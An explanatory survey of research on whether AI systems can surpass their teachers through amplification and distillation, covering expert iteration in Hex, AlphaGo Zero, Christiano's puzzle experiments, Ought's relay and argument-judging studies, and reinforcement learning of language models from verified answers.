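In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of controlled test that the chess study lacked. They invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts, and chose exactly what each simulated expert knew about it. They then trained a language model on the experts' writing and quizzed it. They distinguish three ways the model can outperform the experts.

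In the first, **skill denoising**, every expert writes about everything and makes random errors. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model got more than 80 per cent right at temperature zero. This can work without a majority, because if 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 split among dozens of wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common. At temperature 1 the model was about as accurate as a single expert. Adding more experts of the same skill raised accuracy, which is good evidence that varied errors can produce the effect, although it doesn't prove that they explain the chess results.

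**Skill selection** covers cases where the non-experts share a misconception, so that a vote would go wrong. The model can still do well if people write more about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, transcendence requires

E[(*rₐ* − *r_b*)(*gₐ* − *g_b*)] > 0,

where *r* is how well each expert does on a question, *g* is the share of the text on that question that each one wrote, and E is the average over all the questions. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who wrote more about it.

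A lawyer and a cryptographer might each always be right in their own field and right half the time in the other's, so that each scores 75 per cent on an even mix of questions. If each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1, with no sharpening, would be right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which assumed that every expert was equally likely to have supplied any example. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, and with enough experts the model was nearly perfect. Its accuracy dropped when the experts wrote more about things outside their field.

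The last mode, **skill generalization**, is the hardest. No single expert can answer the question, but two could answer it together. For example, one might know who wrote a certain film, and another might know which award that writer won. The model has to name the award from the film's title.

Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to combine facts when doing so is simpler than memorising. That requires the training text to contain more worked combinations than single facts, with some allowance for the extra complexity of combining. To test this, they trained a larger model on up to 80,000 combinations, each from within one expert's knowledge, then asked it about combinations that crossed from one expert's knowledge to another's.

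| Method | Accuracy on questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple patterns in the data | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 combinations | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts worded in several ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate answer first | Over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, so most of its failures came from not combining two facts it had learned. Writing down the intermediate answer helped because it split the question into two that some expert could answer, much like the questions about salt and sugar in Christiano's example. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection.

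### Pooling and discovery

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that the three modes leave out what they call skill discovery. Discovery would mean finding something that the teachers' combined knowledge didn't contain, whereas in a combined question somebody had already supplied each fact. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about the chess result, writing that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond a human expert.

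Pooling can still lead to work that a single teacher would almost never produce. Take the three players again and suppose a game lasts 40 moves. If each player independently has a two-thirds chance of finding the right move each time, a given player will get through a game without a mistake about once in 11 million games. The blend at temperature zero plays every game without a mistake. On long tasks, that reliability could look a lot like being smarter than any person, even though two of the three players would have found each move.

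Lowering the temperature suppresses ideas that only a few people have. If one player in a hundred sees a brilliant move and the rest all play the same ordinary one, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of the brilliant move from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Likewise, with one Einstein among ten thousand average physicists, the method would favour the average physicists' ideas. Keeping a rare good idea requires a verifier that can recognise it.

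The gain from low temperature also works only once, which limits its use for bootstrapping. Suppose builders run the blend at temperature zero and train a new model to copy its moves exactly. The new model in effect has a single teacher who always plays the same move in a given position. It therefore always repeats any mistakes that survived the first round, as in the second row of the table of three players, and lowering the temperature again changes nothing. A second round of improvement would need new disagreements among teachers or an outside check on which moves are good.

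## Amplification tried out in board games, algorithmic tasks and teams of people

The rules of a board game such as Go determine who has won, so a program can test its moves by playing games to the end. In 2017, two groups of researchers used this feedback to run the full cycle of amplification and distillation, and both produced programs that kept improving over many rounds.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call their version expert iteration. They tried it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite edges. The amplified system is a tree search that explores possible continuations before picking a move, and the distilled system is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead.

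### How search amplifies a network

The search simulates thousands of games from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that the search has already tried until it reaches a new position, then finishes the game with random moves and records who won. Leaving out one refinement, the search chooses which move to try next by giving each one the score

wins/tries + 0.25 √(ln *N* / tries),

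where *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. Suppose the search has tried one move 100 times and won 60 of those games, and has tried another 10 times and won 5. The scores are 0.65 and 0.67, so the second move gets the next simulation. It has won less often, but ten games are too few to judge it by. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most.

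A network can guide this search by adding a bonus of 100*p*/(tries + 1) to each move's score, where *p* is the probability the network gives that move. If *p* is 0.5, the bonus is 50 before the first try, about 0.5 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 1,000. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable, and later depends mostly on the results of the simulated games.

One round of expert iteration has four steps.

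1. The current network plays games against itself, and the researchers take positions from them.
2. The search, guided by the network, examines each position.
3. A new network learns to predict how the search divided its tries among the possible moves.
4. The new network replaces the old one as the search's guide.

### The size of the gains in Hex

Anthony and colleagues measured distillation and amplification separately. They first trained a network to copy a plain search of 10,000 simulations. After several batches of training data, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search while doing no searching of its own. Distillation therefore caused no loss of playing strength that they could measure.

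The network's playing strength depended on what it was trained to copy. One version learned only which move the search chose, and another learned how the search divided its tries among the moves. Both predicted the chosen move slightly more than half the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search tries both often, and a network trained on the tries learns that either will do. Training can then focus on positions where a mistake does more harm.

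Amplification produced a much larger gain. A search guided by the network won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search, a difference of about 600 points by the Elo formula. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but speed mattered far less than guidance. Doubling the simulations in a plain search gave it a win rate of only 56 per cent, a gain of about 40 points.

Later networks playing without any search comfortably beat the guided searches from earlier rounds, as the bootstrapping argument predicts. Expert iteration also learned faster than a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from game results but not from search.

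The finished program won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. A newer version that the researchers couldn't obtain was about 250 points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board. They tested their program only against other programs, so the result is evidence of self-improvement but doesn't establish superhuman play.

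### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

The evidence about human level comes from Go. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which uses an independently developed version of the same method. Its network starts with random internal numbers and learns to give both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses that estimate instead of finishing games with random moves. The network's training loss is

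(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term compares the game's result *z* with the network's estimate *v*. The second compares the search's preferences π with the network's move probabilities *p*, and the third keeps the internal numbers θ small. The second term has the same form as the loss for language models, but the search provides the targets instead of people's writing. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns both by imitating an amplified version of itself and from who won.

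A program that copies its own best moves could play the same games over and over. To prevent this, the researchers mixed random noise into the network's suggestions at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also chose each move with a probability proportional to how often the search had tried it. A new network could generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best network so far. Anthony and colleagues found they didn't need such a test in Hex.

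After training AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, Silver and colleagues held a tournament between versions of AlphaGo, with five seconds per move. They also entered AlphaGo Zero's network without its search.

| Player | Elo rating | Known results against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
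| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | |

The search adds 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, although nobody could play enough games to check this.

This gap measures both how much a single amplification adds at the end of training and how much of the search's strength the network had failed to absorb after 40 days. The loop still worked because each network only had to improve on earlier networks, not match the search. By the end, the network alone played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors, but it was almost 700 Elo points below the version that beat Lee Sedol. The network was clearly superhuman only when combined with its search, so Go provides less support for the idea that a distilled copy can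 give superhuman answers in a single call.

### The network that learned from people

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on amateur games from an online Go server. It predicted professional players' moves correctly 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network after three days of training and 51.3 per cent for a larger self-taught network after 40 days. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting training.

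The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win their games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures come from the manuscript's table of errors, though one sentence in the manuscript reverses them.) Training a network to match human moves more closely would not have given it this ability to judge which side was winning.

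AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so the earlier versions are closer to the case of a human-level imitator. Their networks first learned to predict human moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master both started this way and went on to beat the best players in the world. Developers therefore used a fairly simple loop to turn an imitator of human Go players into one whose moves were superhuman in quality.

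The loop also did more than combine what people already knew. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new variations on them more often. Yet it was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, 89–11. Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games.

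Getting enough computation was much harder than inventing the method. Anthony and colleagues estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their Hex program. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run included 29 million games, with a search at every move.

### What the rules of the game provide

AlphaGo Zero uses its perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the exact position that follows from any move, so it can explore continuations without playing them on a real board, and to determine who won at the end. Even in Go, the researchers had to choose the scoring rules carefully, because human scoring can be ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled who owns each area. They used a version that a computer can apply to any final position.

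Most important work has no equivalent of these rules. Christiano and colleagues used the example of transit design, where data on long-term results might take ten years to arrive. A planner can't quickly try 1,600 possible futures for a city, and even if a simulator existed, somebody would have to check that it was accurate. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, accordingly limits its claim of reasoning beyond the human level to "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games".

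A Go program that couldn't use the rules to judge its moves would be like the network Yudkowsky imagines, which stops improving, or the one Byrnes would deprive of practice games. The success in Go is strong evidence that bootstrapping works when a program has a perfect verifier and simulator, but much weaker evidence that a group of imitators can improve their judgment by discussing it.

### Training without a score

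Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without any outside score. They used five kinds of puzzle and replaced the human with a short program that split each question into easier ones. In one puzzle, a network had to work out where an item ends up after many steps of a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a list to another. Suppose the rule sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. To find where four steps lead from 1, the program queries the network for where two steps lead from 1. If the network returns 5, the program queries it for where two steps lead from 5, and the network should return 4.

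The other puzzles work in a similar way. The last column gives the number of times the researchers called the splitting program during training.

| Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after up to 63 steps? | Take half the steps, then half again, with one extra step if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Find the values of those variables and look up the result | 6,000 |
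| Which label belongs to the group of points containing this one? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| How far apart are two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the first step of the route and measure the rest | 24,000 |
| What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Split the pattern into two narrower patterns and add the sums | 10,000 |

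So few calls were enough because a second network took over the splitting. Ordinary training on correct answers, which the researchers ran for comparison, took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps to learn the puzzles and about twice as much computation per question, but nobody had to supply a correct answer to a full-sized puzzle.

Errors accumulated between levels but didn't ruin the process. The answer to a hard question depended on the answers to several easier ones, so the amplified system was slightly less accurate on the hard question than the network was on the easier ones. The network then lost a little more accuracy when it imitated the amplified system. Because training continued at every level, accuracy rose first on the easier questions and then on the harder ones.

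The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn from a changing, amplified version of itself without becoming unstable. It shows much less about whether a team can outthink its members, because the researchers chose puzzles with a known method for splitting them into parts and built that method into the program. With enough calls, that program could have solved the puzzles without any learning.

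The network and the program also had a reliable source of facts. Although the final answer had no score, the program immediately got the correct answer whenever it asked a basic question, such as where the permutation sends a particular item. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not show whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts. They expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model just to imitate the human.

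### Ten-minute shifts

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, used people to study the part that Christiano and colleagues had left out. It called the subject factored cognition, meaning splitting thinking into small pieces that people work on separately. By July 2018, it had tried this only informally, with one person at a time using a web application called Mosaic (Ought, 2018). Someone who works on every piece remembers the whole problem, so Ought planned tests with about five people to find out how much harder the work gets when each person sees only one piece.

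Mosaic required people to work through a tree of questions and answers. By the end of the year, Ought (2018) had started Relay, a project that dropped this requirement so the researchers could see what strategies people came up with themselves. In relay programming, a person works on a mathematical problem for ten minutes and leaves notes for the next person, who continues from there.

An early sketch of the game used a puzzle about cube numbers. The digits of 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, and the task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes. The game's inventor didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but was 75 per cent confident of solving the puzzle in five hours. Thirty people working for ten minutes each would also spend five hours in total, so comparing their results with one person's would show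 how much is lost by handing over the work.

The handovers were difficult. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), the report on the experiment, includes one participant's account of sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

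The researchers acknowledged that the groups hadn't found the problems easy to solve, and that it was unclear whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software. Calculating how much the division into shifts hurt their results would require knowing how the same people would have done with five uninterrupted hours.

### Judging an argument without reading it all

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) gave people the easier job of checking someone else's argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert was at least 90 per cent confident that each claim was true or that it was false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine them.

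Each judge saw a single step, such as one of the smaller claims with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The judges did not read the review. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments.

| What the argument contained | Claims classified correctly | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
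|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 28 of 51 | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 33 of 51 | 82% | 36% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 34 of 49 | 91% | 42% |

Seeing evidence helped, but the results don't show that splitting the argument further made any difference. The last two rows differ by one correct classification, and some judges of the split arguments had more text to read. Ought also chose the most favourable passing marks for each row after seeing the data. Two other settings it reported for the split arguments gave accuracies of 59 and 55 per cent, while calling every claim false would have given 51 per cent.

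Many mistakes came from information that didn't fit into a single step. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, backed by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". Several remarks spread through the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the second expert had only 200 characters to correct the impression. In other cases, the judges failed to notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. Praise caused a similar problem when a long paragraph conveyed it as a whole but no single sentence did.

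Ought hoped that larger arguments would work better because each step could be simpler, but every added step is another chance for a sound argument to be rejected, since all the steps must pass. The split arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and judges accepted 42 per cent of the true claims. If the steps are independent, that corresponds to passing each sound step about 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass about 1.5 per cent of the time. Some of the rejected claims were badly written, so the true rate for sound steps may be higher, but a larger argument would still need judges who are much more reliable at each step.

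Ought listed further weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited arguments of this size. Many participants also judged several steps of the same argument, which gave them more context than the design intended. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought thought unclear instructions might be one reason.

### What these experiments say about workers with one day each

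Ought's experiments were too small to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Someone with ten minutes can learn far less than someone with a day, and nothing done in either experiment came close to inventing a new training method for neural networks. The relay does show that reading the notes can use up a whole shift, which is one of the ways Yudkowsky's workers might fail.

One commenter on the relay work had never expected a small group to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, and doubted that Ought had either. The commenter thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would help show that amplification is safe, rather than tasks where failure would rule it out. Another participant concluded that amplification could then work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it on a hard exercise using people with limited time. If so, experiments of a practical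 size could support amplification but could provide little evidence against it.

After the film-review experiment, Ought moved from teams of people to language models. A reader of Evans's forum notice about the experiment asked what had happened to the work and what this implied for factored cognition, but no one has replied there. Two members of Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in April 2022, and Ought later released a library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models.

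A shortage of participants is the most likely reason for the change, though the main evidence for this is Ought's plans from 2018. Ought already wanted to delay large experiments until its software could store answers and reuse them automatically, because a tree with thousands of questions needs more labour than a few volunteers can supply. A language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and its developers can start each copy with no memory of the other questions.

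## Experiments with language models that learn from their own amplified output

When developers run the amplification loop on language models, they usually replace the team of helpers with repeated attempts by the model. The model attempts each question many times, and a verifier rejects the attempts it classifies as wrong. This sampling and checking is the amplification step. The developers then distil the result by training the model on the remaining attempts with ordinary next-token prediction, and the retrained model attempts the questions again.

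### Sampling, checking and retraining

The earlier model is right one time in ten, so its twenty tries contain a right answer 88 per cent of the time. A calculator can pick out a correct sum without fail, but many verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, it would accept all 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the 145 accepted answers would be right.

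Results in later rounds depend on why the verifier makes mistakes. The table assumes that the retrained model reproduces the accepted answers in exactly the same proportions.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Verifier errs at random | Verifier always passes the same wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 69% | 69% |
| After two rounds | 98% | 69% |
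| After three rounds | 99.9% | 69% |

If the verifier's mistakes are random, a wrong answer that passes once will probably fail the next time. But if the verifier accepts certain wrong answers every time, training keeps those and removes all the other wrong answers.

Zelikman and colleagues ran an early version of this loop in *STaR* (2022). They had GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), write out its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions about common sense. They trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that too. Its accuracy rose from 36.6 per cent, when it had only a few worked examples to follow, to 72.5 per cent after the loop. That nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about thirty times its size that had been trained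 directly on the answers. On school mathematics problems, the same method reached only 10.7 per cent. The answer key was also an unreliable check on the reasoning, because a model choosing among five options can pick the right one for bad reasons.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025). It started from a base model and gave it no human-written solutions to copy at this stage. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the requested format. The method compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

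advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas STaR discards the wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent with one attempt per question. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, it reached 86.7 per cent.

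### What a second try shows

DeepSeek's model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries.

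Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of tries. Reward training raises the success rate on the first to 90 per cent and lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from 99.4 to 50. The trained model is far more useful, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reward training, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They trained the visual reasoning model themselves and used other groups' trained models for mathematics and programming. For mathematics, they drew between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and usually solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model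 solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version.

To follow the change during training, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
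| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the model's single-try accuracy on new problems had more than doubled, and its pass@256 had fallen by less than one point. From then on, it gained 16 points on its training problems but only three on new ones, and most of the drop in pass@256 came in this period. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems for too long.

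The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In one block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had missed.

With hundreds of tries, a model can reach a right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems, those the models solved in under 5 per cent of attempts. For 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Programming gives stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork. Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model already contains all the trained model's lines of reasoning is less secure. It rests partly on the probability that the base model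 assigned to the trained model's answers, which they measured on only two problems.

The formula for the advantage partly explains this. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts will include a success less than 1 per cent of the time, so the model learns almost nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

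AlphaGo Zero started from random play and still surpassed every human player. Yue and colleagues think language is harder to explore than Go because a model has vastly more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and nearly all the continuations to which the base model gives low probability are nonsense. They found that one kind of training, copying a stronger model's reasoning, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A bootstrapping loop has no stronger model to copy unless its own amplification produces one.

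### Longer training

Within weeks, Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA replied with *ProRL* (2025), which argued that other researchers had stopped training too early and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. They reported that it could then solve some tasks on which the starting model failed however many times it tried. The gains at large *k* were biggest where the starting model had been weakest, and there were none on some mathematics benchmarks.

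The improvement stalled after thousands of training steps and sometimes reversed, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include four of ProRL's researchers, counted the problems that models began or stopped solving after reward training. Across the benchmarks they combined, the models stopped solving more problems than they began solving.

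The dispute depends partly on what "cannot solve" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited tries. But a language model sampled without any cut-off gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. By that definition, it can already solve every problem, and no training could extend its reach. A useful test therefore has to limit the number of attempts, and for bootstrapping the relevant limit is how many attempts developers can run in each round.

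### Where new procedures come from

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a small system of symbols so that they would know what their model had learned from its training text. The rules let the model replace certain strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They trained a network from scratch on single replacements, then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a target letter using at most 256 tokens of work.

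On the harder problems, working one step at a time takes too much room, so the model needs shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". Its first round of training included none. The test had five levels of difficulty, with 16 problems each. Before reward training, the model solved no problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem. After reward training, which used only the three easier levels, 16 tries were enough to solve problems at both.

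Filtered copying, the method used in STaR, improved the network faster at first and then levelled off because it also taught the network invalid steps. The researchers could check every step, and they found that successful attempts often contained an invalid one that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also trained on failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common, and made those steps less likely.

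The effect also appeared in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when it was trained to simplify logic circuits. The model first learned to remove single parts of a circuit. Four levels of the task required shortcuts, and before reward training the model rarely solved any of those problems, even in 1,024 tries. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 tries. It also used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and training had not required, and applied it correctly in seven out of nine circuits.

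This is good evidence that reward can build procedures the starting model would almost never produce, although Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the base model as supplying the ingredients. The problems were hard because the network had few tokens to work with, and it might have solved many of them one step at a time if it had been allowed more.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) uses that distinction to make the most detailed case that training by reward does not add new ability. Yang compared 20 published models trained by reward, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models. Each model attempted every physics or mathematics problem eight times, with limits on answer length. Yang divided the change in accuracy into finishing (answering before the limit), reliability (being right once finished) and reach. Reach is the number of problems where the starting model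 finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the number where the trained model did so.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change. When the starting model had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

Even those few new successes mostly failed to hold up when checked. Yang examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved at a limit of 16,000 tokens. The starting model solved 87 of them in 56 more tries. Another 22 dropped out when both models tried again, and in nine the two answers differed only in form, which left three. Yang found two more among 23 problems checked at other limits.

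Yang also looked for the step that let the trained model succeed where the starting model had failed. In all 26 cases where such a step mattered, the starting model had written the same step in another attempt, but it often failed to carry it through.

Two choices in the method favour this conclusion. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly by copying stronger models, so they had less left to discover. Yang also counts problems that a starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished under finishing or reliability, not reach. If Yang had counted them as unsolved, the reach of one model, a later version of ProRL, would have been 6.7 points at its training limit. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters showed more reach than any smaller model. Part of that reach was answer form, and Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with size.

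### How small improvements reach new problems

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Reward can make a model more reliable at small steps it already knows, which lets it complete solutions that were practically out of reach before. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, perhaps through practice on shorter proofs, it will complete the proof 36 per cent of the time.

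For this to work, the training problems must be hard for the model but within its reach. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains in pass@128 only on tasks that earlier training had not covered heavily, and only with problems at the edge of the model's ability. On familiar tasks, the base model could already solve most of what the trained model could. That would explain why results on mathematics benchmarks tend to favour Yue's side, while results on invented puzzles tend to favour the other. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the order of training also matters. Applying reward directly to a partly trained base model raised accuracy on school mathematics at both one and 32 tries. When the model had first learned from worked solutions, reward mainly raised accuracy at one try.

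Developers can also get outside help with problems the model can't solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the current model's limit. They then gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond that limit, before training by reward. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Sixty solutions can't contain much mathematics, so they may have taught the models how to approach problems more than new mathematical knowledge. But the solutions came from outside the loop, and developers can't assume they will have such a teacher once the model is better than everyone available.

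Search tools can bring in outside information too. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information over many steps. After three rounds of reward training, its best score in two tries exceeded its base model's best in 16. That is a large reduction in tries, but 16 is still few compared with the hundreds at which Yue's base models outperformed their trained versions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when new abilities do appear, they come from the combination of reward, search and new information, not from reinforcement learning alone.

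The bootstrapping argument depends little on whether a skill was completely absent before. A model that goes from one success in a million to one in three gives the next round many more successes to learn from. A more serious problem is that the model's attempts may become less varied, because each round depends on the variety left by the last. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small example in which reward training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-try accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries, from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. If that happened in every round, the model would become more reliable on a shrinking set of problems.

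### Models that judge their own answers

Most questions have no answer key or set of tests, but developers can ask the model to grade its own answers. This helps only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference as the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement in accuracy from keeping, or giving more weight to, the answers that the model itself rates highly.

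Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and its own check accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the check accepts 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 57 per cent right, and the gap between that and the model's original accuracy is 17 points. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and the model could learn nothing from its own marking.

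Song and colleagues found that, with some ways of checking answers, the gap was larger relative to the room for improvement in models trained with more computation. This favours bootstrapping, since better models may be better at correcting their own answers. But the gap was small or absent on questions of fact, where a model that can't produce the right answer usually can't recognise it either. When the researchers repeated the cycle, the gains stopped after two or three rounds and the answers became less varied.

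In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues analyse such a loop as "sharpening". In their simplest version, the model scores each complete answer by the probability it gives that answer. Training on the highest-scoring answers moves the model towards its single most probable answer to each question, so it can give in one try an answer it would otherwise have found only by sampling several and comparing them. The process adds no new information. Like lowering the temperature of a chess imitator, it helps where the most probable answer is right and makes the model more consistently wrong elsewhere.

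The number of attempts needed depends on how likely the model is to produce the best answer. If that answer has a probability of one in 1,000, then 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including it, and about 3,000 have a 95 per cent chance. Huang and colleagues proved that copying the best of many samples is nearly the most efficient method when the model already produces good answers often enough. Reinforcement learning can do better if it deliberately explores. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) applies similar theory to reward training and concludes that when the base model rarely succeeds, the effort needed to find truly new solutions can grow exponentially.

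### Training on unfiltered output

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get worse. Suppose 1 per cent of a text collection concerns a rare subject, and each new model learns from 100 passages written by the model before it. The subject is missing from those passages 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and once it is gone, no later model can learn it.

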